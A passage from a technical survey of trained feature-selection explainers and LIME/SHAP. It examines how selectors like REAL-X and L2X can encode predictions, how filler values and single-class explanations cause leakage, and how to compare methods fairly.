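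The radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's near-perfect rank is good evidence that it marks medically useful regions, but this shows that its explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to a model. If a classifier recognised sick patients by a mark that the hospital's scanner left on the image, a faithful explanation would highlight that mark, and radiologists would rank it last. The selectors here were not explaining a classifier, because they were trained on the recorded diagnoses rather than on a target model's outputs.

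### REAL-X with room for one input

Puli and colleagues found a setting in which REAL-X encodes. In their simulated data, each sample has five inputs, and the third determines whether the label follows the first or the second. When limited to one input, REAL-X selected the one that the label followed and left out the third on at least 80% of samples. On the images of cats and dogs, when limited to one patch of four, it selected the patch that the label followed and left out the deciding patch every time.

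Poor training cannot explain the simulated result. Puli and colleagues did not train a selector there. They searched directly for the selection with the highest average log probability, so they tested what REAL-X aims for. They also prove that this aim leads to encoding in the three-bit example, where c decides whether y usually follows a or b. Suppose c is 1, so that y usually equals a. Depending on which bit REAL-X shows, a perfect predictor earns the following average score:

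| Bit shown when c = 1 | Score if a and b agree | Score if a and b differ |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| b | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When c is 1, showing a is never worse than the alternatives, and by the same reasoning b is the best choice when c is 0. The best one-bit selector therefore uses c to choose between a and b but never shows c. When a and b agree, showing either earns the same score, which may be why the match in the simulation was below 100%.

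REAL-X can leave out the control-flow feature c even without a strict limit on the number of features. Adding c to the selection raises the score from −0.44 to −0.33, a gain of about 0.12. If the penalty λ is larger than that, REAL-X does better without c, and it still selects one bit as long as λ stays below about 0.25. On the generated data, Jethani and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy, which was low enough for REAL-X to keep feature 11. A user who wants short explanations will choose a larger penalty, which is likely to remove a control-flow feature that is useless by itself.

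REAL-X's predictor cannot learn an arbitrary code in which the positions of the selected values signal the prediction. But its selector still processes the whole input and may choose a value for reasons that the explanation leaves out.

### One statistical model behind the selectors

Senetaire and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the values that fill the hidden positions. Their framework, LEX (short for "latent variable as explanation"), treats the selection z as an unobserved variable in a statistical model. The predicted probability of y is an average over the selections that the selector might make:

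$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p_\gamma(z\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\bigl[p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\bigr].$$

Here p<sub>γ</sub> is the selector, p<sub>θ</sub> is the predictor, and x̃ is the input with its hidden features filled in. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed labels, subject to a limit or a penalty on the number of selected features. Senetaire and colleagues prove that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all maximise a lower bound on this likelihood. All three fill in hidden features with zeros, but they differ in how they limit the selection, whether they train the predictor separately, and how they estimate gradients.

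Filling missing features with a fixed value leaves a visible pattern. LEX instead fills them with random values, ideally drawn from the distribution of the missing features given the visible ones. That distribution is hard to learn for images, so Senetaire and colleagues tried approximations, including mixture models and pixels copied from other images.

On one of the generated data sets, they varied the constant from −10 to 9. The selections were good only when the constant was roughly between −1 and 1, whether or not the predictor trained on random masks. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a filler outside the range of the data, although they used zero in their own experiments. Such a filler in theory helps the predictor tell a hidden feature from a real value, but it seems to make the function harder for a network to learn. Once the selector could pick about as many features as the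 formula used, random draws did better than constants on these data sets and also recovered feature 11.

A second test used images with two panels, a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, in random order. The label is the digit, so any pixel selected in the clothing panel is a mistake. With about 10% of the pixels selected, the selector made fewer of these mistakes when the unselected pixels were filled with random draws instead of zeros, with or without REAL-X's kind of predictor.

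With REAL-X's kind of predictor and −1 as the filler, the selected pixels formed the shape of the digit in both panels, even the one that showed clothing. The predictor had trained only on random masks, so it had not learned a code shared with the selector. But a digit classifier may still classify pixels arranged in the shape of a 2 as a 2, whatever part of the image they show. This is one way a selector could exploit a predictor that never adapts to it, and it may also explain some of the seven points that REAL-X lost on the digits.

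LEX brought no clear gain on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise a smile and the correct region was a box around the mouth. In that experiment, Senetaire and colleagues trained the predictor first and kept it fixed, even in versions that used a constant filler. The selector and predictor therefore could not develop a joint code in any version, so there was less for the random draws to correct.

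Every version of LEX was trained on recorded labels, but the framework also covers a variant that matters for faithfulness. It uses the target model itself as the predictor and trains only the selector, to preserve the target model's own outputs. For the model that uses x₁ and ignores its duplicate x₂, the selector has to choose x₁ if the filler for x₁ ignores x₂. If the filler instead comes from the conditional distribution, which is the ideal in LEX, either choice works, and the variant loses its one advantage in separating a used feature from an unused copy.

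### Replacing part of each feature

Hide&Seek returns to joint training and relies on the filler alone to prevent a code. Its first network, Hide, gives each feature j a number m<sub>j</sub> between zero and one. The second, Seek, predicts the label from the mixture

$$z_j=m_j x_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j ,$$

where x̂<sub>j</sub> is the same feature's value from a randomly chosen training example. Ellinson and colleagues compare this to a dimmer instead of an on–off switch. Small changes in Hide's weights produce small changes in z, so ordinary gradient training works without the devices that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X need. When training ends, a feature counts as selected if its m<sub>j</sub> exceeds one half.

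The penalty on the total of the m<sub>j</sub> starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so that the networks learn to predict before they learn to keep that total small. Hide&Seek found 98% of the true features on average with this schedule, compared with 78% when the penalty grew linearly to the same maximum.

The table compares three selectors on data sets with a control-flow feature. Its first three rows use the generated data with independent features. The fourth gives F1 scores on real records of credit-card holders with generated labels, where the holder's age determines which formula applies.

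| Measure | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 11 selected (%) | 100 | 100 | about 51 |
| True features found (%) | 97–99 | 88–98 | 83–90 |
| Selected features that are irrelevant (%) | 3–4 | 4–15 | 1–9 |
| Credit records, F1 | 71–81 | 52–66 | 57–74 |
| Typical run time | 5 seconds | 76 seconds | 79 minutes |

Hide&Seek also selected feature 11 for more than 99% of inputs at every correlation level Ellinson and colleagues tried, up to 0.9. It did not lead on every test, however. On the credit records, between 28% and 39% of its selections were irrelevant. When the label depended on a sum of squares, INVASE had a perfect F1 score and Hide&Seek scored 67. With 100 features, INVASE beat the basic version of Hide&Seek by 84 to 70 on the choice between squares and additive.

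Ellinson and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that leakage is impossible in the ideal case where features are either kept or replaced outright and the replacements come from the conditional distribution. The filled-in input then has the same distribution as a real one, so the predictor has nothing to detect. This argument works for a fixed set of hidden features, but a selector chooses the set after processing the values. They raise this objection to knockoffs, another way of drawing replacements, but it applies to their own argument too.

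Suppose an input contains 100 fair coin flips that have nothing to do with the label. For label 1, the selector keeps every flip that is a 1 and hides the zeros. Random replacements turn about half of those zeros into ones, so the predictor receives roughly 75 ones. For label 0, the selector keeps the zeros and hides the ones, so the predictor receives about 25 ones. The predictor can then tell the labels apart almost perfectly from pure noise, even though every replacement came from exactly the right distribution. The same trick would work against LEX. Random filling therefore still allows leakage, but the selector has to select about 50 features to do it, and a penalty on each would normally outweigh the benefit.

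Scaling features by m<sub>j</sub> creates another difference between the features Hide&Seek reports and those its predictor uses. A feature with m<sub>j</sub> = 0.4 counts as unselected, yet 40% of its value still reaches the predictor. The selected features match the formulas closely, which suggests that this did little harm on the generated data, but a user with real data has no formula to compare with.

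The LEX and Hide&Seek papers report no results from a strong detector of encoding. LEX appeared before STRIPE-X. Ellinson and colleagues published Hide&Seek in 2026 and could have used STRIPE-X, but they report neither STRIPE-X nor EVAL-X results, and their main evidence is the recovery of control-flow features. REAL-X scored 100% on that test, but it encoded once Puli and colleagues restricted it to one input. The obvious next experiment is to run Hide&Seek under an equally tight limit and score the result with STRIPE-X.

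### Networks that imitate a slow method

Another family of trained explainers avoids the problem by learning a different task. These networks output an attribution instead of a selection, and they train to reproduce the scores that SHAP or LIME would give. FastSHAP (2022), which Jethani worked on with Covert, Lundberg's co-author Lee and others, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

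where φ<sub>i</sub>(x; θ) is the score that the network gives feature i, and S is a random subset drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights. This is Kernel SHAP's regression with one network supplying the scores for every input, in place of a new fit each time. Nobody has to compute the Shapley values beforehand.

Encoding the prediction in the scores would not help here, because no second network interprets them. Training compares sums of the scores with v(S) for many different subsets, so a score that served as a signal would only increase the error. The comparison across subsets is essential because, as Jethani and colleagues warn, a network can still encode the prediction if it outputs the coefficients of a linear model for each input and is trained only to predict that input's label. Such a network could compute the label first and then output any coefficients that add up to it.

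An imitator typically fails by being inaccurate, and a tester can measure the error. In the earlier flu example, the exact Shapley values are 0.4 for sneezing and 0.3 for headache. A network that outputs 0.5 and 0.2 gets the total right but is off by 0.1 on each symptom. With many features, the exact values are impractical to compute, but the tester can run the slow method for a long time on a sample of inputs and compare its results with the network's. L2X and INVASE can't be checked this way because no slower procedure defines the selection they should produce.

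*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that the network can be trained on noisy estimates of the scores, which take less compute than accurate ones. If two estimates for similar inputs are 0.3 and 0.5, the squared error is smallest at 0.4, so the noise tends to average out over a large data set. Systematic error doesn't average out, and the network learns it. *Selective Explanations* (Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) estimates which of the fast network's explanations are likely to be poor, and combines those with the output of a slower computation.

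An explainer that perfectly imitates another attribution method is only as faithful as that method. FastSHAP can take v(S) from a substitute model trained on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X. If that substitute is accurate, the scores approach Shapley values with conditional expectations. In the example with two identical features, the unused x₂ would then get half the credit even with zero imitation error. An explainer trained to imitate LIME likewise inherits LIME's choice of neighbourhood. Low imitation error therefore clearly shows that an explainer reproduces the original method's scores, but does not establish that those scores are faithful.

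### Explanations inside the model

All of these methods attach an explainer to the target model without changing the model. A 2026 proposal is to build networks that use the explanation to compute the prediction, so that they cannot make a prediction without it. Some earlier models work similarly. For example, a self-explaining neural network (2018) outputs a coefficient for each feature as its explanation, then computes the prediction by multiplying the coefficients by the feature values and adding up the results.

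Such a design would make clear whether the explanation helped produce the output. It would have no substitute predictor whose accuracy might mislead a user, and nobody would need to test the model on blanked-out images to learn whether the stated contributions affect the output.

A self-explaining network can give an incomplete explanation even when it computes its prediction from the coefficients it reports. Senetaire and colleagues point out that the network can use a control-flow feature to set the coefficients without giving that feature any importance. In a noise-free version of the three-bit example, the network can output the coefficients (1, 0, 0) for a, b and c when c is 1, and (0, 1, 0) when c is 0. Its predictions are always right, but c always has a coefficient of zero. Puli and colleagues construct a similar case with attention, in which one input determines which of two others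 the model gives weight to, but receives no weight itself.

An auditor could look for this by changing the features with zero coefficients and checking whether the other coefficients move. This test also alters the inputs, so it raises the same question of which alterations are realistic. The design also wouldn't help an applicant whose bank already uses an ordinary network. If the bank replaced that network, an explanation of the new model would not give the reasons for the old one's decision.

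## Comparing trained selectors with LIME and SHAP on equal terms

A bank that keeps its ordinary network can run LIME or SHAP on it for each refused applicant, or train a selector once and use it for everyone. Published comparisons give limited help with this choice because they don't set every method the same task. Each method optimises something different, and a test usually resembles one method's objective more than the others'.

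### Objectives that match the test

L2X's training objective is close to post-hoc accuracy, since it selects k features from which a second network can predict the target model's output. Neither LIME's linear fit nor SHAP's division of the output rewards finding a short list of features that preserves the prediction by itself, so both methods can meet their own objectives perfectly and still score lower than L2X on post-hoc accuracy. Infidelity favors LIME and SHAP instead, because L2X never fits its weights to changes in the output.

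The comparison can also be unequal because of k, the number of features selected. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives an example with three features. Together, x₁ and x₂ determine the output, but each is a weak predictor on its own, while x₃ alone predicts the output almost perfectly. The best single feature is x₃ and the best pair is x₁ and x₂, so no ranking is right for both k = 1 and k = 2. SHAP gives one ranking for every k, whereas L2X can be right in both cases because the user trains a separate selector for each k.

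Selectors trained separately to pick different numbers of words may contradict one another. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, trained L2X to pick 5, 10 and 20 words. For one review of a dance show, L2X included "amazing" when picking 5 or 20 words, but not when picking 10. On news articles, its post-hoc accuracy rose from 85.8% with 5 words to 90.1% with 10, then fell to 88.8% with 20.

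### MEED and two ways of scoring

MEED is a trained selector that extends L2X in two ways. Its selector receives the target model's output as well as the input, and a third network learns to predict that output from the features the selector leaves out. The selector is trained to make the third network predict poorly, which penalizes it for leaving out useful features.

In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared MEED with L2X, LIME and Kernel SHAP on the same target models. They set the unselected positions to zero and gave each selection to both the unchanged target model and a new predictor trained on that method's selections. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each one's answer matched the target model's answer for the complete input. The methods selected 10 words of a film review, 25 of the 784 pixels in an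 image of a 3 or an 8, and 64 pixels in an image of one of two kinds of clothing.

| Method | Reviews, target model | Reviews, new predictor | Digits, target model | Digits, new predictor | Clothing, target model | Clothing, new predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.8 | 88.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 73.6 |
| Kernel SHAP | 50.2 | 50.2 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 63.3 | 94.0 |
| L2X | 89.2 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 77.3 | 89.9 |
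| MEED | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 99.8 |

On the clothing images, Kernel SHAP scores worse than both LIME and L2X when the target model does the scoring, but better than both when the new predictor does. Both columns use the same images and pixels. The target model was never trained on images that are more than 90% blank, which makes its scores less reliable. The new predictor was trained on such images, but it could also learn from the pattern of blank pixels, as in keep and retrain.

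When Liang and colleagues removed MEED's third network, the new predictor's agreement on the film reviews rose slightly, from 98.7% to 99.3%, while the target model's fell from 98.5% to 78.3%. The new predictor's agreement can therefore be very misleading. The target model also gave its original answer from the unselected words alone in 97.6% of reviews, up from 59.1%, so the selected words had become almost irrelevant to it. The selector had received the answer as an input and apparently passed it on through its choice of words, a code that only the new predictor could learn.

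The full version of MEED did best of the four methods in every column, but unlike L2X, it received the target model's output as an input. Without that input, its agreement on the reviews drops to 92.5%, which removes about two thirds of its nine-point lead over L2X.

Kernel SHAP's score on the reviews is also suspicious. It is no better than guessing between two classes, and deleting SHAP's ten words left the model's answer unchanged in 99.2% of reviews. Words with the highest Shapley values should have more effect than that, so the likely cause is a small sample of altered copies or a fault in the set-up. Liang and colleagues tuned each competing method as its own paper recommends, but they don't report how many altered copies LIME and SHAP used. They also don't include randomly chosen features as a comparison, which would show how much of the other methods' 89% is due to reviews that repeat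 their verdict.

INFD, another method in the comparison, fits its attributions to minimise infidelity. It preserved the answer for every clothing image but for only 40.5% of the reviews. Liang and colleagues suggest that INFD suits data in which each position has a fixed meaning, such as centred pictures of coats, but not text.

### AIM and the settings of its rivals

AIM trains a network to produce a weight for every feature and every class. As in LIME, the weights have to reproduce the target model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Unlike LIME, AIM uses one network for all inputs, and a selector learns which features to keep in the copies. AIM's training therefore runs the target model on texts with zeros in place of the hidden words, which L2X's training does not do. The post-hoc accuracy test uses the same kind of text.

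Vo and colleagues scored ten words per text with the unchanged target model, averaging over five runs.

| Data set | AIM | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 84.8% | 79.0% |
| Posts with or without hate speech | 93.0% | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| News articles, four topics | 97.9% | 90.1% | 86.6% |

L2X beats LIME on two of the three data sets. It leads by about six points on the film reviews, but in the MEED comparison LIME was slightly ahead on the same collection of reviews with the same number of words. VIBI, a variant of L2X that encourages short explanations, scored 90.8% on those reviews in the MEED comparison and 56.8% in this one. The two comparisons used different settings and different target models, one convolutional and one recurrent, so a score copied from one paper into another's table would mean very little.

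Vo and colleagues gave LIME 5,000 altered copies of each text and tried five widths for its neighbourhood. On the film reviews, LIME's score ranged from 67% to 79% depending on the width, a spread twice as large as L2X's lead. L2X is no less sensitive to its settings. On the hate-speech data, its score varied between 55.8% and 75.3% with the temperature, which controls how close its soft selections come to yes-or-no choices. Vo and colleagues report each method's best setting, which treats the rivals fairly, although a user with a different measure might need different settings.

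"Ten words" also means different things for different methods. LIME's software returns ten distinct words, while AIM selects ten positions, so three of its selections can be the same word, such as "worst".

Vo and colleagues also compared INVASE with LIME on two tabular datasets. The target models were a random forest that predicts university admissions from 12 features and a logistic regression that predicts income from seven. The methods kept six features for admissions and three for income. When averages replaced the other features, LIME preserved the model's prediction for 93.0% of cases in the admissions data and 86.6% in the income data, compared with 91.0% and 81.9% for INVASE. When random noise replaced them instead, LIME's lead on the income data grew from 5 percentage points to 15. If Vo and colleagues trained INVASE on the recorded outcomes, as its inventors did, the comparison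 is unfair because INVASE was not trained to explain these models.

Kernel SHAP appears only in their image experiments, without a stated sampling budget. On handwritten digits it scored the same 67.33% with 200, 300 and 400 pixels. Adding 200 pixels of any relevance should have changed some answers, so this result, like SHAP's 50.2% on the reviews, probably reflects a problem with the sampling or the ranking.

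### The price of an explanation

The L2X paper compares the methods' running times on its four synthetic data sets, all on one graphics card, with LIME and SHAP using their default number of altered copies. Once trained, L2X was the fastest method at explaining 10,000 inputs, and it was still faster than LIME and SHAP when its training time was included. Training takes the same time however many inputs are explained, so L2X would have a smaller advantage, or none, with fewer inputs.

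Jethani and colleagues report figures from which one can calculate the break-even point:

$$N^{*}=\frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{query}}-t_{\text{pass}}} .$$

The break-even number of inputs is the training time divided by the time saved on each input by using one pass through a network instead of repeated queries. LIME took 138 minutes to explain 2,163 electrocardiograms (ECGs), or 3.8 seconds each. REAL-X took 89 minutes to train and then explained all of them in about a second, so it takes less total time after roughly 1,400 ECGs. On 2,500 photographs of retinas, LIME needed 6,649 minutes and REAL-X needed 3,611, nearly all of it for training, so the break-even point is again about 1,400. Training a selector would therefore soon save time for a hospital that explains every scan, but might never do so for a small lender.

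Training an explainer doesn't always save time over a single test set. FastSHAP took 2,039 minutes to train on hospital discharge summaries, while LIME explained all 3,063 test passages in 1,340 minutes.

Running times are hard to compare without the number of queries. Liang and colleagues report that LIME takes 0.03 seconds per film review and L2X takes 0.0001, excluding training. Vo and colleagues report 551 minutes for LIME on the same collection, which is at least 0.66 seconds per review if they used no more than the full 50,000, or about 20 times as long. Hardware and sampling budget may each explain part of the difference, but their effects can't be separated because the MEED paper doesn't report its sampling budget.

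### Explanations that favour one class

LIME and SHAP explain one class at a time. The user chooses the class, usually the predicted one, and each score measures how much a feature raised or lowered that class's probability. If a test keeps only the features with the highest scores, it keeps the evidence for that class and hides the evidence against it. When the chosen class is the true label, Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage, because the choice of features reveals something about the label that the input itself does not.

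They prove with a small example that the leak can make an explanation predict the label better than the complete input does. Feature x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability equal to their average. Suppose x₁ is 0.1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.3. If the label is 1, the explanation shows only the uninformative x₂, and the probability of that label given the feature shown rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If the label is 0, the explanation shows only x₁, and the probability of that label stays at 0.7. Over all inputs, the average log probability of the true label is −0.65 given both features and −0.55 given only the feature shown.

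A method that uses only the input cannot, on average, add information about the label. This holds when the method explains the predicted class, because the prediction comes from the input, but the explanation can still exaggerate individual predictions. In one example, the predicted class has a probability of 0.5 given both features, but 0.75 once the explanation hides the feature that counts against it.

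Jethani and colleagues propose explaining the whole output distribution instead. Their method, SHAP-KL, computes Shapley values with a different value for each subset of features:

$$v(S)=-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(Y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(Y\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

This value is zero if the subset gives every class the same probability as the complete input does, and negative otherwise. Suppose a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge summary states that the patient denies chest pain. Hiding the word "denies" might raise the apparent chance to 80%. When ordinary SHAP is used to explain readmission, it gives the shortened text a higher value than a subset that leaves the chance at 55%. SHAP-KL gives the shortened text a value of −0.16 and the other subset a value of 0.

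They tested ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from ECGs, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries. They revealed the highest-ranked features in steps, from none to all. At each step, an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs estimated the probability of the true label. The evaluator was trained on recorded labels rather than the target models' outputs, so the scores measure how much information the revealed features contain about the outcome.

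On all three tasks, many of the methods that explain a single class scored higher with part of the input than the evaluator did with all of it when they were given the true label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, a network trained to output the same values in one pass, generally did not, though each slightly exceeded the full-input score on one task. This could not happen with a perfect evaluator, so the excess indicates the size of the evaluator's error. The single-class methods exceeded the full-input score by more, so leakage is the likelier explanation for most of their excess. On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images, SHAP-KL again stayed below the full-input score, while its single-class counterpart rose above it.

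In practice nobody has the true label, so Jethani and colleagues also ran the comparison with the predicted class. The table shows the log probability of the true label, averaged over all the steps, so values closer to zero are better. The last row, calculated from the class frequencies in the test data, is the score for giving every input the same probabilities.

| Method | ECGs | Retinas | Discharge summaries |
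|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | failed to train |
| Class frequencies alone | −0.27 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

This is a fairer test of LIME and SHAP than most, because Jethani and colleagues tried several budgets between 512 and 8,192 altered copies and chose the best. REAL-X, the only trained selector, should have had an advantage throughout because its predictor resembles the evaluator. It had the best score of all ten methods on the ECGs but the second worst on the retinas, and it failed to train on the summaries with any of five penalties.

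The retina scores are hard to interpret. LIME, SHAP and SHAP-KL barely beat the class frequencies, and REAL-X does worse. The test images were spread equally over five grades of disease, while 73.5% of the whole collection shows healthy eyes. An evaluator trained on that collection will predict a healthy eye until it receives enough of the image to change its prediction, so much of the score may reflect this default. On the summaries, LIME, SHAP and SHAP-KL score too close together to separate, and without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell whether any of them does much better than chance.

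AIM shows more directly what choosing the class can do. Vo and colleagues used it to select the ten words in a film review that best supported each class, regardless of the classifier's original answer. When given the words selected for one class, the classifier predicted that class for 98.1% of reviews. The figure for the other class was 99.0%. Vo and colleagues present this as a useful ability, but it also means that nearly every review contains ten words that make the classifier answer "positive" and ten that make it answer "negative". AIM's post-hoc accuracy of 99.6% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the selected words.

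The classifiers were also more confident with the ten words AIM selected than with the full texts. On the hate-speech data, the log-odds of the predicted class rose by 1.40, which multiplies the odds by about four. With LIME's or L2X's words, the log-odds fell by about 1.1. If a classifier is uncertain about the full text, a faithful selection of words should not make it nearly certain.

Single-class explanations are still useful when the class of interest is the same for every input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. The risk is that someone will read an explanation of one class as an explanation of the whole prediction. Checking the explanations for the other classes would reduce that risk, but few users have time.

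The objectives of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X cover the whole distribution, so these methods don't favour a class in this way, although all three can still encode.

### Why LIME and SHAP are not a reference standard

LIME and SHAP scores contain errors, so agreement with them is not a reliable test of a selector. Both methods use randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can rank its features differently. Suppose the linear fit leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, each word is present in half the copies, and two words have true weights of 0.05 and 0.03. With 200 copies, the number used in the 2026 benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, a run puts the two words in the wrong order about 31% of the time. With 5,000 copies, this happens less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes far more copies than features, so long texts need more copies.

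Stability tests pick up this noise. Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered versions of each input and measured how much the explanation changed. Liang and colleagues used a related test on the clothing images, where LIME scored 61.0, SHAP 84.6 and L2X 1.8, with lower scores better. Part of the difference may come from sampling, since LIME and SHAP draw new samples every time, while L2X makes no random choices once trained. Running LIME twice on the same unaltered input would measure that part. L2X's low score is not evidence of faithfulness, because a selector that always picked the same pixels would score zero, the best possible result.

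LIME and SHAP also query the target model on inputs unlike its training data. Jethani and colleagues included a version of SHAP, called SHAP-S, that avoids this by querying a substitute model trained on randomly masked inputs. SHAP-S scored −0.095 on the ECGs, −1.623 on the retinas and −0.614 on the summaries, almost the same as ordinary SHAP, so the substitute brought no measurable benefit here. Querying a substitute also makes it impossible to tell which of two duplicate features the target model uses.

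More copies and more realistic inputs would not answer the formal objections to Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the output responds to a change. For example, if a model has only one input, that input's Shapley value must equal the output minus the average output. If a drug dose gives a risk of 0.8 and the average risk is 0.5, its Shapley value is 0.3 whether a slightly larger dose would raise the risk or lower it.

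The proof applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference from a baseline and combine linearly across models. It doesn't show that the scores divide that difference incorrectly. Someone who wants to know the effect of a larger dose can run the model with a larger dose, which is the kind of direct query Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The result doesn't favour selectors either, because selecting the dose as a feature doesn't show whether a larger dose would raise or lower the model's output.

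Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of values that fixes the prediction. Two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, are enough for an example. The model outputs 0.25 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 1 if x₂ is 0, and 0 if x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output at 0.25, and x₂ makes no difference. The calculation for x₁ is

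$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.25-0.375)+(0.25-0.125)\bigr]=0,$$

while x₂ gets −0.125. A user who trusted the ranking would pick the feature that had no influence on this output.

The zero that SHAP assigns to x₁ is a correct average, because learning x₁ first lowers the expected output by 0.125 and learning it second raises it by 0.125. Shapley values divide the gap between this output and the average output, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva ask which feature values guarantee the output. A comparison with selectors therefore cannot treat the top of a SHAP ranking as the right answer if the goal is to find a sufficient set of features.

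Researchers have also shown that someone can build a model so that both LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

For example, a tester comparing L2X, LIME and Kernel SHAP on a classifier of film reviews could remove most of the inequalities described above by taking the following steps.

1. Freeze one trained classifier and use it throughout. Train L2X on the classifier's output probabilities, not the reviewers' ratings, and take the main scores from the classifier itself. Decide beforehand whether the question is which words are enough for the answer or which words it depends on, and choose sufficiency or comprehensiveness accordingly.
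2. Define a feature as one word position for every method, and compare selections of 5, 10 and 20 positions. Train L2X separately for each number, and also report how its selector for ten words does at 5 and 20, since SHAP has to use one ranking for all three.
3. Use the same replacement value in the explanations and in the test. If the test fills gaps with a mask symbol, LIME and SHAP should query the classifier with that symbol too, and L2X's predictor should train with it. Repeat everything with deleted words to check whether the order of the methods changes.
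4. Match the information about the class. L2X explains the whole output distribution, so its natural opponent is SHAP-KL, using the frozen classifier's outputs for the subset values. LIME and SHAP applied to the predicted class belong with a selector that also receives the predicted class, as MEED does. In both cases, measure the change in all the class probabilities, so that an explanation gains nothing by exaggerating one of them.
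5. Add two baselines. One picks words at random. The other picks the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data, without using anything else from the classifier.
6. Add a known-answer test. Train a second classifier on reviews with a planted word that decides the label, and confirm that changing the word changes the output before scoring any explanation. A second planted word that decides which of two others counts would test for missing control-flow features.
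7. Check for encoding by comparing the accuracy of L2X's own predictor with the frozen classifier's accuracy on the same words, and by computing STRIPE-X. Apply STRIPE-X to LIME and SHAP as well.
8. Tune every method on separate reviews with the same amount of effort. Report the number of queries per explanation, the training time, the hardware and the spread over several random seeds, and plot LIME's and SHAP's scores against their budgets to show whether they have levelled off.

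The label-only baseline is the most likely to change how a result is interpreted. Suppose 1,000 test reviews give a post-hoc accuracy of 90% for L2X, 88% for LIME, 87% for the label-only baseline, which picks words typical of the predicted class, and 70% for random words. L2X's lead over LIME is small, since its standard error is about 1.4 points if the two methods fail independently. Both clearly beat random words, so both find words that support the answer. But the label-only baseline does nearly as well without examining how the classifier works, so these scores can't show that either L2X or LIME found the words the classifier used. The tester would need the planted words to check that.
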